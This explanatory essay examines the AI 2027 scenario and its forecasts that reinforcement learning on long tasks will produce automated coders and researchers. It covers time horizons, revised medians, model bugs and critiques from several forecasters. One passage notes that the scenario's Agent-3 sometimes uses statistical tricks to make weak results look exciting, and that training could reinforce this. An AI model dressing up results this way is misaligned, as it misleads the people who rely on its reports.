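# AI 2027 and the forecast that reinforcement learning on long tasks will automate AI research

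## What the forecasters predict and how their dates have moved

On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of artificial intelligence (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* follows a fictional company that trains AI systems on longer and longer pieces of computer work. In time the systems can do all of the company's programming, and then its research on making better AI. The disputed claim is that companies which keep training AI agents on long tasks will end up with automated programmers and then automated researchers. Other forecasters expect the training to become too expensive as the tasks lengthen, or to produce skills of little use outside tasks with a checkable answer.

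Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland is a forecaster who ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen came from AI safety research and policy. Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard, estimated how much computing power AI companies would have, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. A companion document, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), gives the reasoning behind the dates. The forecasting firm FutureSearch supplied separate estimates from three professional forecasters for that document.

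Lifland later described the intuition behind the early date in a podcast interview, AXRP's episode *50* (2026). When the project began in 2024, Kokotajlo thought that AI systems were already very good at most things except "long-horizon agency", meaning work that takes many steps. Such work requires an agent to break a problem down, notice its mistakes, tell whether it is making progress and change its approach if it isn't. Companies had done little training aimed at this, and Kokotajlo thought a few more tenfold increases in that training might be enough.

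### Training on tasks that a computer can check

A language model becomes an agent when it can use tools. The model writes a command, a computer runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries a task and a scorer grades the result. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Agentic RL applies RL to tasks that require many steps and tool use.

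Suppose the task is to repair a calendar program that shows some appointments an hour late. The agent gets the program's files and a one-line complaint from a user. It opens files, runs the program, reproduces the fault, and guesses that the code mishandles the change to summer time. It edits a function, which breaks something else, so it undoes the edit and tries another. After four hundred steps, it declares the job finished. The scorer runs only at this point, using sixty tests that the agent has never seen, and gives a 1 if all of them pass and a 0 if any fails. The company has the agent attempt the same repair many times, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the attempts that earned a 1. The task, the software it runs in and the scorer together make up an RL environment.

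The calendar repair is a verifiable task because a computer can check the result reliably and with little computation. No set of tests exists for a job such as finding out why the company's newest model reasons worse than the last one and recommending what to try next. The agent could write a persuasive report that is wrong, and the company might discover the error only after using weeks of computing time on the recommendation. Experienced researchers might also disagree about the report.

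Both coding and research include tasks on each side of this line. Lifland and Jurkovic drew on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with objective scores, such as making a piece of training code run faster. Much ordinary software work, however, starts from a loose request. Their forecast treats this as a separate hurdle, in which an AI that can complete month-long software projects with clear instructions and tests must still learn to do so with only a vague description of what the project should deliver. Jurkovic allowed three months of progress at the 2024 rate for this step, Lifland six and FutureSearch eighteen.

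### Time horizon

The forecasters use the "time horizon" to measure how long a task an AI can manage. The measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. For each task in a collection, mostly in software, METR either times skilled people or estimates how long they would take. It then records how often an AI succeeds at tasks of each length and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses a chosen success rate.

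A model that fixes four in five of the faults that take a programmer 20 minutes, and half of those that take two hours, has an 80% time horizon of 20 minutes and a 50% time horizon of two hours. A horizon therefore means little without its success rate. In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic started their extrapolation from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which METR had measured for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The figure of about 14 hours in the AXRP interview is a 50% horizon, so it should be compared with the two hours that Lifland roughly recalled for a year earlier, not with the 15-minute figure.

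The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task would take a person, not how long the AI works on it. On METR's tasks, the AI systems of early 2025 were about five times as fast as people. The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify at around 20 times the figure for METR's collection, though its author had expected a factor of about four. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, the horizon appears to be two or three times shorter than METR's. Forecasters who predict when AI will reach a one-month horizon therefore need to specify the kind of task.

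### Three milestones

The forecasts concern three different milestones, and much of the confusion about them comes from mixing these up.

The 2025 forecast was about the superhuman coder, which is roughly an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Under Lifland and Jurkovic's exact definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. For a company with 200 research engineers, that means 6,000 agents, each doing in an hour what takes the best engineer most of a working week. The tasks include writing the code for an experiment, but not thinking of the experiment or deciding that it deserves priority.

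Since December 2025 the group has forecast the automated coder instead. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this as an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The group also defines it by what the company would prefer. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This version doesn't specify how many copies of the AI must run or how fast. It could also be met while human engineers were still contributing something, because it only requires that losing them would hurt the company less than losing the AI.

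A company with either kind of coder would still need someone to decide what the code is for. A superhuman AI researcher could do that too, because it must have research taste as well as coding ability. Research taste is skill at choosing what to study and which experiments to run, and at interpreting the results. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the milestone roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste of a middling researcher at a leading company, but their definition doesn't require it.

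### The forecasts

Except in the last row, the table gives medians, the dates by which each forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. These are overall judgements, which can differ a good deal from the results of the forecasters' own models. In April 2025, for instance, Lifland's two models had medians of 2027 and 2028, but his overall forecast was 2030. The August 2026 figures come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), in which Brendan Halstead gave a forecast for the first time.

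| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Jurkovic 2028; Lifland 2030; FutureSearch 2033 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029; Lifland mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028; Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo November 2027; Halstead January 2029; Lifland January 2030 |
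| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: likely in 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown |

The milestone changes twice down the table, so only the three automated coder rows can be compared directly. In those rows, between December 2025 and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two years earlier and Lifland's about two and a half. Lifland's entries for April 2025 and August 2026 are both 2030, but the first is for the superhuman coder and the second is for the automated coder. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the superhuman coder "similar but somewhat stronger" than the automated coder, so the August 2026 forecast is slightly more cautious because it gives the same date for an easier milestone.

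The forecast dates moved later through 2025 before moving earlier through 2026. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the two men's past median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out, the end of 2029 by August 2025 and December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's went from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 and reached 2035 by November.

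The forecasters' political assumptions also shifted, or at least became clearer. In the April 2025 document, they assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown. In August 2026 the group admitted that it had not been clear on this point since. Its supplementary material implied an allowance for such slowdowns, while some authors explicitly made none. Since that admission, the group has forecast how AI will progress if it advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no decision by governments or companies to hold back.

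A single date also doesn't show how unsure each forecaster is. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put a 10% chance on an automated coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance on one by April 2030. Halstead's 10% date was the same, but his 90% date was January 2050. Lifland's 10% date was June 2027 and his 90% date was October 2070. The three forecasters' 10% dates were therefore within five months of each other, while their 90% dates spanned four decades. They disagree mostly about how likely it is that something will hold up progress for a long time.

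This lopsidedness also explains how the scenario could be set in 2027 when its authors' medians were later. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in a note added to the scenario in November 2025 that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published it, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail on one side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster in early 2025 gives a milestone a 2% chance of arriving in 2025, 10% in 2026, 16% in 2027, 13% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 49% thinly over the decades after. The most likely single year is 2027, but the cumulative probability passes 50% only in 2029, and the forecaster gives a 72% chance that the milestone will come after 2027.

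When AI Futures Project published its new model in December 2025, several newspapers compared the group's old most likely year for AGI with its new median and reported the difference as the size of the delay. The group objected that this was the wrong comparison, and that its members had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. Both objections are fair, but the newspapers were right that the forecast had moved later, since Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had slipped by about two and a half years. The group also conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. Readers could understandably take the title "AI 2027" for a prediction, especially since the scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in a specific month, March 2027.

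The November 2026 forecast makes a stronger claim about 2027 than the original did. Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive by the end of 2027, and they attribute the change mainly to a new METR estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's forecast moved further. In August he gave even coding only a 50% chance of being automated before 2030, but less than three months later he expected AI research, including coding, to be automated in 2027. The forecasters now put the chance of AGI before 2028, as defined for their earlier medians, at between 35% and 65%.

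## How AI 2027 gets from training agents to automated research

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, a company called OpenBrain trains a series of systems, Agent-1 to Agent-4, and uses each one to help build the next. The scenario describes what the agents practise, but the forecasts published with it support its dates mostly by extrapolating how fast agents have been improving.

### What the agents practise

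OpenBrain trains Agent-1 in late 2025 to be especially good at helping with AI research. Coding is a convenient place to start because a computer can give automatic feedback on code and OpenBrain has plenty of its own code to train on. By early 2026, Agent-1 has made algorithmic progress (better training methods, as opposed to more computing power) 50% faster, so OpenBrain discovers in one week what would have taken a week and a half without AI. Agent-1 is still bad at even simple tasks that take many steps, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before.

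In January 2027, Agent-2 gets far more practice at long tasks. OpenBrain generates large amounts of synthetic data with Agent-1's help and keeps only the best of it. It also spends about $4 billion a year paying people to record themselves doing long tasks, which is enough for 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour. Such recordings would be useful because RL can only reinforce successes, and an agent that never finishes a month-long task has none to reinforce. Finally, Agent-2 trains with RL almost continuously on video games, coding problems and research tasks. Each day OpenBrain updates the weights using data that the previous day's version generated.

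In AI 2027, Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments. Its research taste is weaker and matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. Even so, algorithmic progress is three times as fast as it would be without AI.

In March 2027, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs, which it builds into Agent-3. One lets a model carry its intermediate thoughts forward as long lists of numbers, which hold far more information than written text. The other is a better form of iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which trains a model on its own best work.

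### Iterated distillation and amplification

IDA alternates between two steps. In the amplification step, the company uses much more computing power than usual on each task. The model thinks for longer, uses more tools, consults other copies or makes many attempts, and the company keeps only the best results. In the distillation step, the company trains a new model to get the same results quickly and with less computing power. The company then repeats both steps with the new model. AI 2027 cites the Go-playing program AlphaGo as the precedent. AlphaGo searched ahead to find better moves than its neural network would have picked alone, and training then taught the network to pick those moves without searching.

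Suppose an agent succeeds at the calendar repair described earlier one time in twenty. The company runs it a hundred times, uses the hidden tests to find the five or so attempts that worked, and trains the agent on those. The resulting model succeeds one time in four. The company can then move on to repairs that the first model never managed.

The company needs the hidden tests to know which five attempts to keep. A recommendation about what to research next has no such tests, so in the scenario the models pick out the good recommendations themselves. By early 2027 they are good enough at judging subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, for IDA to improve them at many tasks that a computer can't check.

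Kokotajlo and colleagues assume this improvement in judgement without explaining what produces it, which makes it one of the weakest steps in the story. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with their description of Agent-3, which sometimes uses statistical tricks to make unimpressive results look exciting. If those tricks fooled the model judging the results, IDA would train the next model to use more of them.

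### From automated coders to automated researchers

Agent-3 is the scenario's superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which do as much work as 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast. This makes algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because extra coders are of limited use without good ideas for experiments and the computing power to run them. The overall pace of AI progress roughly doubles, since about half of that progress comes from adding computing power, which Agent-3 doesn't speed up.

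Research taste is harder to train than coding because feedback takes longer to arrive and there is less data. OpenBrain therefore has its automated coders build RL environments to train research taste. The older environments gave an agent some chips and instructions for an experiment, then graded its engineering. The new ones give about a thousand copies of an agent a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research challenges, then score them on how impressive their progress is. Automated coders could plausibly write the software for such an environment very quickly, but it also needs a scorer that can tell impressive research from research that only looks impressive. This step therefore depends on the same assumption about judgement as the wider use of IDA.

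By June 2027 algorithmic progress is ten times as fast as it would be without AI. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, a single copy of which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. They make algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast, and would speed it up more if OpenBrain had more computing power for experiments.

To date this last stretch, Lifland explained on AXRP, the group estimated how long human researchers would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher without AI help, then divided by the speed-up that the AI would provide. The dates therefore don't come from an estimate of how quickly RL can teach research taste. With the figures Lifland recalled, three years of human work at five times the speed takes about seven months. Lifland considered the estimates of human working time the method's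 biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone for them.

### Where RL enters the forecasts

Lifland and Jurkovic used two models to forecast when a superhuman coder would be developed. Neither model has a term for the amount of reinforcement learning, its cost or how well its results carry over to other work.

The simpler model, time-horizon extension, starts from the 15-minute horizon of early 2025 and estimates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. METR's horizons had doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 onward. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9. RL comes in only as part of the explanation for the recent acceleration, which they thought might be due to companies scaling up "agency training". If so, the forecast implicitly assumes that scaling up this training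 will continue to help.

The second model, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts with a forecast of when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with objective scores. It then adds the time needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work at an AI company, such as handling very large codebases or running several connected projects. The forecasters estimated each gap in months of progress at the 2024 rate, and the model shortens the total to account for AI speeding up research. Lifland gave this model more weight than the simpler one.

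One of these gaps, "feedback loops", is the hurdle mentioned earlier of working without tests or clear instructions. The ranges around the three estimates are very wide:

| Forecaster | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 3 months | 0.5 to 18 months |
| Lifland | 6 months | 0.8 to 45 months |
| FutureSearch | 18.3 months | 1.7 to 58 months |

For FutureSearch, whose forecasters doubted that general planning ability would come soon without cheap feedback, this was the largest of all the gaps.

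Lifland argued for a small gap on the grounds that an AI able to do hard, long tasks with reliable feedback should not find vaguer tasks much harder. Long tasks contain many smaller pieces of work that already require similar skills. For example, a programmer who spends a month on a project with a full set of tests still has to make many decisions that no test covers. As a reason for doubt, Lifland noted that progress on checkable benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effect on real work had been smaller than he would have expected. AIs might keep improving at checkable tasks largely by trying many things and seeing what worked, a method that helps little on tasks without clear feedback.

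Jurkovic tried to estimate the gap from RE-Bench, where an agent can make several attempts and keep the best-scoring one. Jurkovic guessed that this advantage was worth 4 to 8 months of progress. If it was a third of the whole gap, the gap would be 12 to 24 months. Jurkovic then halved that, because an AI that could handle very long projects would already have crossed part of the gap. The result, 6 to 12 months, is well above the final median of 3 months. Jurkovic had lowered the bottom of the range because RL on easily checked tasks might generalise well to other tasks, and in this model a lower bottom also lowers the median. The forecast therefore partly reflects a hope that skills will carry over, which is a judgement rather than a measurement.

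Jurkovic also compared METR's tidier tasks with its messier ones, which resemble real work more closely. On tasks of under an hour, AI reached its best success rate on messy tasks 15 months after reaching the same rate on tidy ones. On longer tasks the lag was 7 months. This comparison is better evidence than intuition, but AI succeeded on only about 10% of the long, messy tasks, so it provides little evidence about AI that can do such tasks reliably.

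### The assumption that each doubling gets easier

The simpler model depends heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant. Lifland gave a 45% chance to superexponential growth, and Jurkovic gave it 40%. In that case, the model made each doubling 10% shorter than the last. Both gave a 10% chance to growth that slows down, and the rest to a constant doubling time.

Lifland's median requirement for a superhuman coder was a horizon of 10 work-years, or 20,000 hours. Getting there from 15 minutes takes about 16.3 doublings, or 73 months if each doubling takes 4.5 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, so 16.3 doublings take about 37 months, roughly half as long.

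| Horizon required | Doublings | Months at a constant 4.5 each | Months if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic's median) | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 work-years (Lifland's median) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 work-years (top of Lifland's 80% range) | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |

The last column never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings the coder needs, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, 45 months after March 2025. Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates of the required horizon differed by a factor of about 80, which makes a difference of 28 months if the doubling time is constant but only 8 months with the reduction. These figures exclude the speed-up from AI helping with AI research, which both models add.

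Peter Johnson, a reader who examined the model soon after it came out, objected that its results hardly depended on what AI could currently do. His objection holds for the superexponential case, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the AI of early 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks, reaching a 10-year horizon would take 27 months longer with a constant doubling time, but less than 4 months longer in the superexponential case. Lifland at first defended the model, then agreed that it gave unreasonable results when the starting horizon was very low.

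A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a longer critique in June 2025, arguing in part that the data didn't favor this particular curve over others. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable parameters. Both matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, though they found titotal's alternative less plausible. They also replied that without any built-in acceleration, their model would still give more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. That supports taking 2027 seriously as a possibility, but it also implies that much of the probability came from a curve the data didn't favor over the alternatives.

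Lifland has since argued more fully for acceleration. He argues that some future AI should be better than the best human at practically every task of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. A horizon that keeps doubling at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so growth must speed up at some point. Lifland also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks requires few new skills, whereas going from one minute to five requires many. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether the acceleration starts at a time horizon of one hour or one year, or how strong it is. On AXRP, Lifland described the original 10% as a crude choice that seemed "roughly reasonable". He expects the gap between AI's success rates on short and long tasks to narrow as growth accelerates, but said that this did not seem to be happening yet.

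### Corrections to the 2025 models

In May 2025 Lifland revised both models, crediting Johnson with suggesting or inspiring the changes. The simpler model's median for the superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the other model's from December 2028 to March 2030. Lifland lowered the probability that growth was superexponential from the start, raised the probability that it would become so as horizons lengthened, and replaced the 10% figure with a range. These changes added about six months to the simpler model's forecast.

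A more important error in the original models was the assumption that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so the same effort yields less over time. Accounting for this added 13 months to the simpler model's forecast and 8 months to the other's.

In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed a bug in their code for benchmarks-and-gaps. In the model, AI speeds up research by a factor of about 1.1 at the start and, in Lifland's median case, by 8.5 once there is a superhuman coder. Halfway there, the factor should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the median forecast about nine months later. Titotal had also objected that running the original calculation backwards implied far slower AI progress in 2022 than Jurkovic's own estimates allowed. The intended formula can't produce that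 result, because its speed-up factor never falls below 1.

The same month, AI Futures Project replaced both models with one new model. Its forecasts for full coding automation were three to five years later than the old ones, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. The new model ties the time horizon to "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms and data. Lifland now puts the chance of superexponential growth at 90%, twice the original figure, but gives a wide range for how strong it would be.

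That range still has a large effect on the forecast. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, Thomas Kwa reported that changing this one parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to pin the parameter down. His own model tracks the share of AI research work that AI can do. It has 8 parameters instead of 33, and uses neither time horizons nor superexponential growth. If AI does half the work almost instantly and humans take as long as before on the other half, research labour is twice as productive. The model's median date for automating more than 99% of the work is late 2032. Kwa described the inputs as educated guesses and put little weight on the exact date, but the result shows that a forecast of automation in the early 2030s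 doesn't require an infinite time horizon.

### From time horizons to coding uplift

Kwa suggested measuring how much AI speeds up the people who build it. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues adopted a version of this as their favourite method. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they track the excess over 1 and assume it doubles at a steady rate.

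Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The amount by which uplift exceeds 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The required uplift affects the date much less here than the required level did with time horizons. If an automated coder needed an uplift of 32, the median in the group's full model, it would arrive only about four months later. But a doubling time of 10 months would delay it to early 2030, and a starting uplift of 1.2 would delay it to May 2029.

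Both of those inputs are uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR believed was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier, so the excess over 1 had doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo's group lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the latest model was unusually far above Anthropic's trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to other researchers who thought growth was slower.

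Coding uplift is closer to what the forecasters care about than success on a set of test tasks, but it is becoming harder to measure. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, who worked at METR when he recorded the interview, said that developers no longer wanted to work without AI for a comparison. Uplift also reflects everything that makes AI more useful to engineers, from larger models to better tools, so even an accurate trend wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from RL on long tasks, or whether more of that training would continue it.

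## Why other forecasters expect this training to stall or not carry over

### Skills tied to the tasks that taught them

Kokotajlo's group expects agents that practise checkable tasks to get better at work in general. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, predicted in *A Bear Case* in March 2025 that RL on language models "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". Ruthenis expected RL to produce tools that work reliably on particular tasks but fail on others. Training models on other models' judgements might help with work that has no easy check, but only by a fixed amount. The forecast in AI 2027 depends on models continuing to get better at judging such work.

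Ruthenis based this on his view that language models can solve problems whose solutions appear in their training data, plus problems very close to those. A person who can do one task can usually do a similar one, but a model may do the first very well and fail at the second. On this view, more training gives the model more memorised patterns but little ability to go beyond them. Long projects are especially hard because each step takes the agent further from anything it has memorised. Ruthenis noted that in early 2025, software agents broke down once a codebase became complex, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops.

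A longer time horizon on METR's tasks wouldn't necessarily refute Ruthenis. METR had listed ways in which its tasks are tidier than real work, and he thought this made the results a poor guide to real-world ability. Events could still refute his forecast that language models would be very useful tools by the 2030s, but not engineers who work alone and do the work of ten. He still thought some new approach might produce AGI in only 5 to 15 years.

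He also said that AI solving mathematics might invalidate his other predictions. He didn't expect that to happen, and he doubted that checking conjectures faster would lead to major new ideas even in mathematics.

### Patel's dilemma

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made a related argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He pointed out that AI companies were buying RL environments to teach models specific skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this is a waste of money if models will soon learn on the job as people do, because they could learn Excel by using it, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

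Patel gave the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do that would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist does many other small tasks that also depend on local knowledge and change from day to day. Building a training process for each task would not be worthwhile, whereas a new colleague would need only a few explanations and some practice.

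Patel had heard the argument that this clumsy training only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn properly. He called that "super implausible". Humans had failed to solve the problem for most of a century, and he didn't see how a system without a child's ability to learn would solve it. He also thought the companies' spending on teaching models to use PowerPoint counted against the idea, since an AI researcher doesn't need that skill. This last point is weak, because a company that expects to automate research soon still needs revenue in the meantime, and customers will pay for a model that makes good slides.

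A commenter who defended AI 2027 under the essay accepted that learning on the job might be 10 to 20 years away at the current pace of research. The commenter argued that if, a few years from now, a model can do nearly all the coding and is fairly good at analysing experiments, the remaining 5 to 15 years of work might take only 1 to 3. That is a fivefold speed-up, slightly more than the fourfold one that AI 2027 attributes to its superhuman coder. The argument answers Patel only if research can speed up that much while models still lack the ability to learn on the job, which Patel thinks researchers need.

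The reply also questioned whether learning on the job requires a new method at all. Models already use information in the text they are given without any change to their weights. Pretraining, the first stage of training, gives a model a broad understanding of the world by teaching it to predict text. Practice in enough varied RL environments might give it a similarly broad ability to act. Such an agent could work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation and keep notes for later. This contradicts Ruthenis, and it can be tested. If it is right, agents trained in more environments should pick up unfamiliar tasks faster, without further training.

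Finally, the reply suggested that a large group of agents could learn even if a single agent couldn't. The group might notice that it lacked a skill, build the necessary training environments with the equivalent of thousands of engineers, and train on them. It might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but tens of thousands of copies would be collecting it. The reply gave winning a war as an exception, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars. AI research falls in between, because agents can run thousands of small experiments but a company can afford very few full-scale training runs.

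In June 2026 Patel was still doubtful, asking in *The next paradigm* what RL environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson. By 13 November he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He expected superintelligence by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason, including an AI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ruthenis had named mathematics as the field that might prove him wrong, but didn't say how much of it AI would have to solve.

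In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published on 24 November 2026, Patel still said that models are worse than humans at almost everything and can't do his video editor's job. But he now thinks they can automate AI research without that broader ability, an idea he had found very implausible a year earlier.

### The cost of feedback on long tasks

Even if skills carry over, companies may be unable to afford enough practice on long tasks. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, described a general version of this problem in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world. Her "horizon length" is roughly how much experience a model must go through before the training procedure can determine whether a small change made the model better or worse. (METR's time horizon is a different measure.) When a model predicts text, feedback comes at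 the next word, but the agent repairing the calendar program gets none until the hidden tests run after four hundred steps. In Cotra's framework, the computing power needed for training rises in proportion to horizon length. Other things equal, training with feedback that takes an hour to arrive needs 3,600 times as much computing power as training with feedback that takes a second.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made a similar argument about information in October 2025. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if the agent was equally likely to pass or fail. If the agent succeeds one time in twenty, each result carries about 0.29 bits on average. Pretraining provides feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word), but an agent may produce a million tokens before it gets a single pass or fail. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL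 for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimated that the move to RL had cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

A training method that gives a model less information doesn't always teach it less. Patel discussed this with three AI researchers in September 2026, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. One was Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, whom Patel had quoted in December as leaning towards later dates. According to Zhang Yaqi's Chinese-language report on the discussion, *How far are we from RSI?*, Millidge said that a model trained to copy examples must match every token, including many that don't matter, while with RL it learns only whether its answer was right, which is what it most needs to know. He also said that training on large amounts of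 synthetic reasoning takes models about 80% of the way before RL begins, so they have less to learn from RL.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord also estimated the returns to RL from published results. He started with two charts that OpenAI released with o1, its first reasoning model. They show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Letting the model think for longer, with 100 times as much computing power per question, raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computing power for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the RL line is half as steep, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take a 10,000-fold increase. Results for o3, a later model, fit this estimate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL.

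Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each GPT generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining as the one before. Other researchers had estimated that matching a 100-fold increase in training takes about 1,000 times as much thinking, or three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does, so matching one step between GPT generations would take six, or about 1,000,000 times as much RL.

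Companies had been able to increase RL so much because they started with so little. The table shows how the total cost of training changes if pretraining stays at 100 units.

| RL | Total training | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row by July 2025. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind and might manage one more cheap tenfold increase. Another million-fold increase was infeasible, because for Grok 4 it would mean replacing each of 200,000 chips with five data centres and using five years' worth of the world's electricity. Companies could still let models think for longer, but they would pay for the extra computing every time they used the model. That recurring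 cost would be a problem for AI 2027's superhuman coder, which has to run in thousands of copies on 5% of a company's computing budget.

In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that the data on RL scaling were thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Both points weaken Ord's conclusion. His estimate relies heavily on charts from OpenAI, which had removed the computing figures. It also describes what more computing power would achieve with the methods of 2024 and 2025, whereas AI 2027 expects the methods to improve. For instance, the scenario's company pays people to record themselves doing long tasks, and a model can learn from every step of a recording.

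The cost also depends on whether companies have to train on tasks as long as the ones they want done. If practice on one-day tasks also teaches an agent to do one-month tasks, companies can avoid most of the expense that Cotra and Ord describe. Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten, who also took part in Patel's September discussion, partly attributed RL's steady gains to this kind of carry-over. But in a 2025 footnote, Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that growth in time horizons might slow down if each new length required a lot of training on tasks of that length.

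### Better environments are already part of the trend

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) against the sudden jump in ability that some people expected once companies replaced their poor RL environments with good ones. He thought companies had been improving their environments all along, and that this already accounted for much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. A steady trend is the sum of many hard-won improvements and would slow without new ones, so better environments were a reason to expect progress to continue at the same pace.

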